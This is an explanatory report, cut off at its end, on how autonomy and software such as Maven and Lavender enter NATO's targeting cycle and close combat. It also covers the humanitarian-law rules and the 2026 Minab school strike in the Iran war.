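# Autonomy in the Military Targeting Cycle and in Close Combat

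## What are the targeting cycle, close combat and autonomy?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how, and finding out what the attack achieved. Large armed forces organise it as a targeting cycle, a repeated sequence in which a force sets aims, develops targets, matches weapons to them, attacks and assesses the result. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and other staff do much of this work, and they can spend months on one enemy system. An infantry soldier who meets an enemy in a trench also chooses a target, but in seconds and without a staff. Sensors and software now do some of the work in both settings.

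The subject's terms come from military doctrine (a force's official guidance on how to operate), the law of armed conflict, and a policy debate about weapons that can attack without further human action. The same word can mean different things in each. For example, a planning staff "selects" an enemy howitzer by putting it on a list, perhaps weeks before anyone shoots, whereas an autonomous weapon "selects" it when a sensor reading matches a stored pattern, just before the strike.

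### The six phases of the targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the main Western account of the targeting cycle, divides it into six phases. An enemy howitzer that is shelling a town can illustrate all six.

1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, approves broad target sets, and the commander of the joint force turns its direction into military objectives. The output is the targeting annex of the operation plan. Nobody has named the howitzer yet. The council has approved enemy artillery as a target set, and the commander wants the shelling to stop.
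2. Target development. Analysts study the enemy's artillery as a system, with its guns, observers, radios and ammunition supply, since the weak point may lie somewhere other than the gun. They then establish what the howitzer is, where it stands, what it does and why it matters. A validation board, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, checks the proposed target against the commander's objectives, the law and the quality of the intelligence. The output is an entry on the joint target list. Valid targets that need special conditions go on a restricted list, and protected objects go on a no-strike list.
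3. Capabilities analysis. Specialists work out which weapon, and how much of it, would produce the effect that the commander wants. They also estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property nearby. They may recommend a non-lethal means instead. The output is a draft list of targets in order of priority.
4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment. The commander approves the list and allots each target to a component of the force. The output is the approved joint prioritized target list, which has the standing of a formal order to attack. In this example the howitzer goes to the air component.
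5. Mission planning and force execution. The air component's staff settle the aircraft, munition, hour and direction of attack. The output is a component order, here an air tasking order, and an aircrew carries it out.
6. Assessment. Staff examine whether the strike had the intended effect and what else it damaged. The output is a recommendation to the commander, either to attack the howitzer again or to take it off the list.

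Putting a target on a list does not make an attack on it lawful, and NATO requires a separate legal assessment before any engagement. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on exercises, targeting courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, describes phases that overlap, run at the same time and feed back into one another. Work on a target continues for as long as the target and its surroundings keep changing. If the howitzer's crew tows it into a schoolyard, the old estimate of civilian harm no longer applies and someone has to make a new one.

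### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

The fifth phase contains a shorter sequence that governs the attack itself: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Ekelhof notes that staff have considered weapons before this point but nobody has launched one, which is why debates about autonomous weapons concentrate here.

For the howitzer, the sequence might run as follows. A drone's camera picks up a long shape under a net, and an operator decides to look closer (find). Further sensors confirm that it is a howitzer and give its coordinates, and the staff estimate how long it will stay there (fix). The drone keeps its camera on the gun so that the staff don't lose it and can see when civilians pass by (track). The staff then check the limits on civilian harm, the military's own orders on the use of force, and the position of friendly troops and aircraft. They choose the weapon,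 and an officer with the necessary authority approves the attack (target). An aircraft releases its munition while others monitor the scene (engage). Finally, analysts look at what remains of the gun (assess).

The "target" step thus consists mainly of checking and approval. By this point the howitzer has been approved as a target twice, first when the commander signed the prioritized list and again just before the strike. Between the two approvals, the assigned unit repeated much of the earlier planning in finer detail.

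The 2021 doctrine adds a step, "exploit", between engaging and assessing, for using any opportunity the attack creates. NATO prescribes the full sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess) for targets that turn up during an operation. The sequence can therefore begin with a gun that is not on any target list, and the staff must then develop, validate and prioritise it along the way. NATO also offers component commands two other sequences, one of which special operations forces use most.

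### Deliberate targeting, dynamic targeting, fire in contact and close combat

Deliberate targeting means attacking known targets that a staff developed and approved in advance. NATO distinguishes scheduled targets, which a force attacks at a set time, from on-call targets, for which it has planned the action without setting a time.

Dynamic targeting means attacking targets that a force finds, or becomes able to attack, too late for the planned process. It usually takes place within the current period of operations, normally about 24 hours. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) contrasts a particular enemy vehicle that a staff has already developed as a target at a particular place with enemy vehicles approved only by type, each of which still needs work when it appears. The two methods can overlap, as planners prepare an on-call attack by the deliberate method but the force normally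 carries it out by the dynamic one. Under either method, an officer with authority over engagements must approve the attack.

Fire in contact is shooting by troops already engaged with an enemy, where the soldier or the immediate commander decides on the spot. The nearest term in doctrine is "combat engagement", which NATO defines as action against an adversary, outside self-defence, when events move too fast for deliberate or dynamic targeting. Roorda, who worked from an earlier edition of the doctrine, adds that units returning fire do not need approval for each attack. He also acknowledges that dynamic targeting, combat engagement and self-defence can be hard to tell apart in practice.

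Those distinctions matter legally as well as administratively. Belgium entered a reservation to the 2021 doctrine because the doctrine's diagram of the different kinds of engagement seemed to understate the role of the law of armed conflict in self-defence. Belgium considers that the law still applies in self-defence.

Close combat is fighting by ground forces against an enemy near enough to hit with direct fire, which is fire aimed at a target the shooter can see. It often takes place among buildings or in trenches. Some people use the term only for hand-to-hand fighting and fighting within grenade-throwing distance. Under the direct-fire definition, the range depends on the weapon. It is a few hundred metres for a rifle and a couple of kilometres or more for a tank gun, so a tank duel across open fields is close combat under this definition but not under the narrower one. Close combat is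 not among the key terms in the first chapter of the targeting doctrine.

NATO states in the preface that its targeting procedures "do not apply to close combat". The law still applies, but a squad clearing a house need not have any equivalent of the boards, lists and approvals used for the howitzer. Ekelhof similarly excludes automated self-defence systems from her study, on the ground that their users follow no elaborate targeting process.

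Fire in contact and close combat overlap but are not the same. Fire in contact describes how someone decides to shoot, while close combat describes the distance and setting of the fight. A warship that returns fire at long range is in contact but not in close combat. A platoon storming a trench is in close combat, and it fires in contact once the defenders appear, even if its commander approved the plan of attack the day before.

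### Autonomy belongs to functions

An armed machine may have to move, search for targets, identify them, aim and fire. It can perform some of these functions without human help while a person performs the others. An uncrewed ground vehicle might drive itself along a track while a soldier at a screen searches for targets and shoots. A ship's close-in defence gun cannot travel by itself, but in automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles. The gun is an autonomous weapon system and the vehicle is not, even though the vehicle looks more independent.

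American policy follows the same logic. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It covers armed platforms that are remotely operated or crewed, so a crewed tank can come under it because of a single function.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, points out that there is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. The two most useful definitions are similar. When the US directive first appeared in November 2012, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, quoted its definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation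 that promotes the law of armed conflict, first published a position paper on these weapons in October 2025 and later updated it. That paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines them as systems that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention.

The ICRC describes the mechanism in more detail. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors fits a target profile, the set of readings that it treats as a target. A profile might combine the shape, heat and speed of a type of military vehicle. This does not require artificial intelligence, so the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, alongside certain munitions that circle over an area before they strike. The ICRC is arguing for a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest, whereas the directive assigns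 responsibilities within one defence department and aims to make failures rarer and less harmful.

Both definitions leave out a good deal that newspapers call autonomous. Suppose again that someone wants to destroy the howitzer:

- A pilot at a distant console finds the gun on a video feed, aims and fires. The aircraft is remotely operated.
- Software scans satellite images, marks the gun as probable artillery and recommends an attack to an officer, who decides. The software is a decision-support system.
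- An operator designates the gun, and a missile locks on and steers itself there. The missile has autonomy in guidance, but a person chose the target.
- An operator launches a munition to patrol ten square kilometres and strike whatever matches its profile of a howitzer. The munition is an autonomous weapon system, and the operator does not know which gun it will hit, or when.

The ICRC's paper excludes decision-support systems, as well as weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. These systems can still cause harm. An officer may approve a decision-support system's recommendation without examining it, and the system still counts as decision support because the definition depends on who has the decision, not on how well that person makes it.

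Activation is the moment after which a weapon needs no further human action to select and attack targets. Roorda focuses on a slightly different moment, after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this moment comes when the trigger is pulled. For a cruise missile that a crew can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. In Roorda's example of a platform sent out to find and attack tanks, it comes at launch, before the platform has detected any tank. The two moments differ when a human supervises the weapon. For example, a defensive gun in automatic mode can fire without human action, but an operator can still stop it.

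People have already set the goals, approved the target sets and chosen the time and area of use, so Roorda doubts that a weapon "selects" anything in the full sense, although that is the usual term. The ICRC agrees that the decision to launch is always human. It replies, in effect, that a user who knows only the type of target, and not the particular object, time and place of the strike, has less to go on when judging whether the strike will be lawful. Both descriptions are accurate, but Roorda and the ICRC disagree about how much a decision made in advance can cover.

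### The revision of the American directive in 2026

The Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force in June 2026. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The American definitions of 2012 and 2023 may therefore no longer be current.

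Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego criticized the order in a letter to the secretary of defense, warning that a hurried update could put American and allied personnel at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force.

Commentators also disagreed about the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, recommends tightening the existing categories because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS considers the larger change of counting the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would move the boundary between decision support and weapons, because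 software that only recommends targets is part of that chain.

### The basic rules of international humanitarian law

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict whether or not a force uses the targeting cycle. Its duties fall on people, and the ICRC stresses that commanders and combatants must judge the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out, and remain accountable for those judgements. Before fielding a weapon, states conduct a legal review to determine whether their forces can use it lawfully. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force. They may be stricter than IHL, but they may not permit anything it prohibits.

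Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A howitzer meets the first condition by its nature, while a hotel meets it only through its use or purpose, for instance while troops are living there. Civilians lose their protection only if, and for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. Distinction also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

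States disagree about how to treat people and objects whose civilian status is in doubt. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to presume that such a person is a civilian, and applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The United States, in a reservation to the NATO doctrine, denies that customary law contains any such presumption and argues that the presumption might require more certainty than combat allows.

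Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The assessment depends on what a person could reasonably expect at the time of the decision, not on hindsight.

Precautions are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise incidental harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, given the information reasonably available. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm would be excessive, and give effective advance warning where circumstances permit. If attacking any of several targets would yield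 a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

A person is hors de combat when they are out of the fight because of surrender, capture, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Nobody may attack such a person unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The protection covers even enemy soldiers who were lawful targets a few seconds earlier. A related rule forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

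## Which steps of the targeting cycle are being automated?

Software now does some of the work in every phase of the targeting cycle except the first, in which political leaders and commanders set the aims. It does the most work in target development, where it sorts intelligence and marks possible targets, and in matching weapons to those targets. Only a few kinds of weapons, chiefly air-defence systems and some munitions that circle over an area, attack without a further human decision. Most of the public documentation concerns American systems, and this section begins with one of them, Maven, because it covers so much of the cycle.

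### Maven, TITAN and ASTARTE

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software look through drone video because analysts had a backlog. Ekelhof wrote in 2018 that a single drone's video feed occupied at least three technicians, that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets, and that the services could still process only 10 to 15 percent of what the drones recorded.

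The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, grew out of that project. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can pick a possible target on the map, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result without changing systems. Language models, the software behind chatbots, answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role, but its future there is in doubt because in 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have dropped its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies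 to stop using Claude within six months.

TITAN (Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node) is a US Army ground station that gathers sensor data and passes targets to artillery units. ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution) is a research programme for managing crowded airspace so that shells, missiles and aircraft do not collide. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), an essay by a field artillery officer, examines TITAN, ASTARTE and Maven in counterfire, or shooting at enemy artillery. All three recommend attacks to a person but do not fire, so they count as decision-support systems.

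Maven's largest test has been the war with Iran. The United States began its air campaign on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Within a week, Central Command confirmed that it was using AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a March statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

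It is less clear how much of this pace came from Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance, and Al-Monitor (2026) inferred Maven's central role from the pace of the strikes. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Cooper described the early campaign as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. These comparisons use different baselines, and neither separates the effect of the software from the effect of the number of aircraft and missiles available.

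Reports also differ on what the language model, Claude, did. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times account fits better with CSIS's description, in which computer-vision models find objects and language models look for patterns among thousands of these detections.

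### Phase 1: aims and guidance

No documented system sets the aims of a campaign. Those aims depend on political direction, law and the commander's judgement, and a language model can at most summarise documents or draft options for the staff. Automation elsewhere in the cycle still affects this phase, because a staff that can produce targets quickly may keep producing them without asking what they are for. US Air Force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that a staff absorbed in daily detail can end up doing "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

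In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says of the war in Iran that forces use AI systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Iran was still striking American forces in the region nearly nine months into the war, though that doesn't prove that the software failed. Other former officials told O'Connor that it had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, and that the people behind it might be unable to keep up.

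### Phase 2: intelligence analysis and target nomination

This phase takes in the most data. Maven's computer-vision models scan satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. Other software has narrower uses, such as an American project Ekelhof describes that is meant to find mobile missile launchers and alert an analyst when one shifts from a harmless to a threatening posture. To do this, the software must learn what normal activity looks like. Another program works out where a photograph was taken, so a picture of a launcher on social media could lead analysts to its position within minutes.

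Automation probably does save time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. This is one man's recollection of work before his own project, but it broadly agrees with what Ekelhof heard.

People still have to confirm the software's labels. Before the validation board considers a target, they must also vet it, which means checking the intelligence behind it. A label such as "truck" or "launcher" covers only a small part of what they need to check.

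Mistakes at this stage come in two main kinds. In the first, the software misreads the image, for example by marking a water tanker as a missile launcher. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, since accuracy varies with the object, the sensor and the weather. In the second, the software reads the image correctly but the record attached to the place is wrong. The worst known American targeting error of the Iran war was of this second kind, which better image recognition does not prevent.

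### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

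An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the main database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

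There were later chances to catch the mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, describes compressed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI. Vetting is optional in American practice, and it remains unclear whether anyone vetted this target. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. The company has since developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it.

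Early reporting blamed people rather than software. In March 2026, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare old satellite images with new ones, would have had little reason to doubt the target. The later account of overreliance is compatible with this. Nothing suggests that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction. The staff seem to have treated Maven as if it checked the records it gathered.

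The evidence is limited because the detailed accounts trace back to one body of reporting and to anonymous officials, and the Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said the Pentagon meant to wait until after the elections at the earliest.

### Ekelhof's argument about target selection

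Eight years before Minab, Ekelhof described a similar problem. People who debate autonomous weapons concentrate on the attack itself, and so look for human control there. Ekelhof argues that people select targets over several phases, from the first approval of target sets to the commander's prioritized list, and that they make most of the choices before anyone loads a weapon.

Software that influences the early choices therefore affects all the later ones. If a program decides which one percent of the video an analyst sees, the analyst can't use the other 99 percent to identify targets or to question them. If it labels a group of men "combatants", officers at later steps start from that label. Each decision narrows the options that follow, so the officer who approves the attack may have full authority but very little left to decide. Because people can lose control in this way before any weapon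 is involved, Ekelhof prefers to discuss autonomous targeting rather than autonomous weapons.

She gathered her evidence inside the process, from exercises, courses and more than fifty practitioners. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research. It is good evidence of how Western staffs work and what worries them, but it can't show how often software misleads them, and little such software was in use in 2018.

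The article includes a widely repeated estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. The figure comes from an interview with one intelligence specialist at the Pentagon. Ekelhof reports it without endorsing it, and her argument needs only the weaker claim that intelligence work often determines what ends up on the target list. A study by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, supports her argument more firmly. It used operational data from drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan and found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process of engagement, including planning and training, not only the aircraft.

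Ekelhof does not think automation must weaken control. Software that shows a staff more of the battlefield may strengthen it, provided someone has thought about how the work changes. Concentrating on weapons is also defensible, because a mistake on a target list can be corrected until launch, whereas an autonomous weapon removes the last person who might have corrected it. The weapon therefore adds to the problems with target lists, and how far careful planning can compensate depends on how long the plan remains accurate.

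### Lavender

The best-known dispute about software in target development is over its use to identify people, rather than buildings or vehicles, as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of an Israeli system named Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely each resident of Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war.

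The officers said that a check on a sample had found about 10 percent of the markings to be wrong. The people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of fighters, people who shared a fighter's name, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

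The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own stricter orders.

This reply confirmed that Lavender exists and that it holds information on suspected members of armed groups. The claims about the error rate and the length of the reviews still rest mainly on the officers' testimony. So far as is publicly known, the military has not released the test results or review records that could confirm or refute it. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that commentators quickly drew a parallel with Gaza when reports of Claude's role in Iran appeared. The parallel is loose, because the public descriptions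 of Maven mostly concern finding objects and places, and an image can often confirm what an object is but cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

### A list of 1,000 proposed targets

To see how much depends on the reviewers, suppose that software and analysts together propose 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and that the reviewers never reject a correct target.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors caught | Errors left | Targets left on the list | Share of the remaining list that is wrong |
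|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 25 | 75 | 975 | 7.7% |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| Nine tenths | 90 | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |

Even very good reviewers leave ten wrong targets on the list, and any one of these could be a school. The number of missed errors also grows with the list. If faster software doubles the list from 1,000 targets to 2,000 at the same error rate, reviewers who used to catch half the errors must catch three quarters to keep the number they miss at 50.

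They would have to do so in less time per target. Twenty people each working one 12-hour shift have 240 hours between them, which gives them a little more than 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if they do nothing else.

A second round of review helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. Two independent reviews that each catch half the errors leave 25. If both teams consult the same outdated database, the second may catch nothing new, and 50 remain. At Minab the information that would have disqualified the target sat in a separate system, so further reviews of the main database would probably have repeated the mistake. (People also tend to trust automated advice too much, or sometimes too little, which changes the share that they catch.)

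### Phases 3 and 4: pairing weapons with targets, and the commander's decision

Computers have long helped with this work. Ekelhof mentions the Capability Analysis Tool, which estimates how effective a non-nuclear weapon would be against a target, and the program DCiDE, which estimates harm to civilians and their property. Both do calculations that specialists would otherwise do by hand.

Maven combines such estimates with live information about the force. It uses the target's position and the location, range and fuel of nearby units to rank the options by measures such as distance and time to strike. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that staff used to move this information by hand among eight or nine systems. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a cell of about 20 people from the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024,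 matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The result comes from exercises rather than combat, and CSIS does not report the cell's rate of wrong targets.

In artillery, the output can be a complete fire command, which tells the guns what to shoot and how much. Commanders issue guidance in advance on how to respond to each type of target, and the software applies it. The Lieber Institute's essay warns that if the operators cannot change or override the command, the system has in effect decided how much force to use, even though a person formally authorises the shot. The essay would therefore require commands that people can edit, crews who can work out the answer themselves, and regular checks that the guidance in the software still matches the commander's. It would also have units specify who may change the no-strike lists and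 the settings for estimating civilian harm.

The commander then approves the list and assigns the targets. Many of the possible errors at this step look like ordinary paperwork. A population estimate may list a district as empty after refugees have filled it, or a ranking of weapons by speed may put a large bomb available now above a smaller one half an hour away. According to the essay, the greatest legal risk is that a commander accepts a recommendation as though the software had already settled proportionality. Even with an estimate of the number of civilians at risk, the commander still has to judge whether that number is excessive for the advantage expected.

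### Phase 5: planning routes and strikes

Once a unit has its target, planners choose the aircraft, route, refuelling and timing, and keep friendly aircraft out of the path of friendly shells. They have to account for weather, air defences, fuel, the positions of other forces and the state of each unit. ASTARTE is meant to help with the airspace part of this planning. A gunner who can see which airspace is clear can fire sooner, and a planner with a better picture of the area may also avoid harming civilians.

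The wider planning process is less automated. The American air tasking cycle, which produces each day's flying programme, has taken 72 hours for decades. CSET uses the cycle as a case study to argue that decision-support software could shorten it, but does not describe a system already in service. The main obstacle is that much of the necessary data exists only at individual units, in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself.

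The same obstacle leads to a typical error, in which software plans an otherwise sound route that relies on a broken tanker aircraft because the slide reporting the fault is stored on somebody's laptop. A planner who knows the squadron may notice, but this becomes less likely with less time and fewer planners.

### Phase 5: recognising and tracking the target

During the attack, software compares live video or radar images with patterns it has learned, marks a matching object and tracks it as it moves. Some experimental uncrewed combat aircraft can reportedly identify a threat by themselves and send the data to an operator, who approves or refuses the attack. Ground robots and weapon sights use similar functions at much shorter range.

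The operator has to confirm that the object in the tracking box is the one the commander approved, and that nothing around it has changed. Trackers are prone to switching to the wrong vehicle when two similar ones pass under a bridge. The picture on the screen looks as steady as before, so an operator who glanced away has no reason to suspect an error.

### Phase 5: releasing force

Few weapons carry out this step without a person, and the oldest are defensive. Ekelhof names the American Phalanx gun, which protects ships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome. Each can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage an incoming threat, then check whether it has destroyed it. Radar supplies the data, and the target profile consists mostly of speed and path. The crew decide when to switch on the automatic mode. Combat aircraft have a more limited version, in which the crew flick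 a "consent" switch at the start of a mission and the aircraft then releases flares and other decoys by itself when it senses a threat.

Some loitering munitions use the same principle to attack. The Israeli-made Harpy flies over an area and dives on radars whose signals match those in its memory. Its operators choose the area, the time and the kind of signal. Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, although the press often describes both kinds in the same terms.

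The typical error is to attack an object that fits the target profile but is not the enemy. In 2003 a Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F-18, and Ekelhof considers the investigations into that loss still relevant. At Minab, by contrast, the Tomahawks struck the site that planners had put on the target list, as far as the published accounts show. Closer human control over the missiles in flight would have helped only if the controller had known about the school.

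### Phase 6: assessing the damage

After the strike, software can compare new images with old ones, estimate the damage and add the result to the target record. The Lieber Institute's essay describes this as one of Maven's practical advantages, because artillery staffs often receive such assessments late or not at all. It adds that the law of war doesn't generally require an assessment after every attack, but that having one can prevent a needless second strike.

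Analysts still have to judge what the damage means. A crater beside a burnt-out gun is easy to classify, but the gun may have been a decoy. Effects on an air-defence network or a population's loyalty are much harder to see, and Ekelhof points out that civilian harm may be discovered only when someone investigates on the ground. Software that counts destroyed objects from above can miss these problems, so it will tend to report success.

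A quick assessment also does not guarantee any follow-up. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school at Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the government had still not publicly accepted responsibility more than six months later.

| Phase and task | Data that go in | What the software produces | What the person still does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
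| 1. Aims and guidance | Political direction, law, strategy | At most, summaries and draft options | Sets the aims and limits | The staff generate targets that serve no clear aim |
| 2. Intelligence analysis and target nomination | Satellite and drone images, signals, radar, databases | Marked objects, patterns, proposed targets | Confirms labels, vets and validates targets | An old record describes a school as a military site |
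| 3 and 4. Pairing weapons with targets, and approval | Target type and position, available units, fuel, population estimates | Ranked options, fire commands, estimates of civilian harm | Edits or rejects options, judges proportionality, approves the list | A commander treats an estimate as a finished legal judgement |
| 5. Route and strike planning | Weather, air defences, airspace, state of units | Routes, timings, clear airspace | Checks and approves the plan | The plan relies on an aircraft that is out of service |
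| 5. Recognition and tracking | Live video, radar, heat | A mark that follows the object | Confirms that it is the approved target | The mark jumps to a similar vehicle |
| 5. Release of force | Sensor readings that the weapon compares with a target profile | An attack, in a few defensive weapons and loitering munitions | Sets mode, area and time, and sometimes supervises | A friendly aircraft fits the profile of a threat |
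| 6. Damage assessment | Images from before and after the strike | Estimated damage, updated target record | Judges the effect, looks for civilian harm, advises on another strike | A destroyed decoy counts as a success |

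## How do planned attacks differ from attacks on targets found during an operation?

Planned attacks and attacks on newly found targets go through mostly the same checks, but they differ in how long the checks take, who makes them, and how much can change between the last check and the strike. Before a planned attack, a staff has time to study the target from several sources, but some of what it learned may be days old when the bomb lands. When a target turns up during an operation, the staff has fresher information but less of it, and perhaps minutes to act. Soldiers already under fire have only seconds to decide, without a staff to help them.

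These differences matter for autonomous weapons because the person who launches one has to decide before it finds its target. Lawyers and researchers have argued since at least 2015 over whether a decision made that early can cover what the weapon later does.

### A planned strike by an F-16

*Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post by Ekelhof on the ICRC's blog, describes a routine planned mission. The post gives her own views and rests largely on interviews. On a cloudy night with heavy rain, a crewed F-16 has to bomb a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation.

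The pilot receives a target package before the flight. It describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the points the bombs should hit, the recommended number and type of weapons, and a weather forecast. It also includes an estimate of the harm to civilians, which here is low if the crew follow the protective measures the planners chose.

The mission then follows the usual sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, but the planners have already done most of the work. To find the compound, the pilot flies towards coordinates already in the aircraft's computer. To fix it, a pilot would normally confirm with sensors that it is the right target, but in this weather the pilot typically does not confirm it by eye and relies on the aircraft, the bomb's guidance and the validation at headquarters. Tracking a building takes almost no effort. By the target step, intelligence staff,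 legal advisers and the commander have finished deliberating, and if the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, the pilot may well have permission to strike without asking again. Once the aircraft is within range, the bomb's computer indicates the best moment for release and the pilot presses a switch, which aircrews call "pickling". The bomb then guides itself to the coordinates.

The pilot therefore decides how to fly the aircraft and whether to go through with the release. Other people chose the compound, judged that it was a military objective and weighed the harm to civilians. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis. The assessment afterwards may show only that the bomb hit, and others have to find out what it achieved.

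Article 36, a British campaign group, argues that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise real human control. The F-16 pilot might not meet that standard, although nobody calls the F-16 an autonomous weapon. One could reply that the pilot does more than react to a prompt, because the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks the better question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls the important decisions, because many people make them at different points in the cycle.

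Her example shows that one person can fire the weapon after others have judged whether to attack. The example is a favourable one because the target cannot move and the planners expect little harm to civilians. If a family had moved into the compound after the last surveillance, the pilot could not have known. This was roughly the problem at Minab, where the planners' information was years out of date.

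### A dynamic strike on a howitzer

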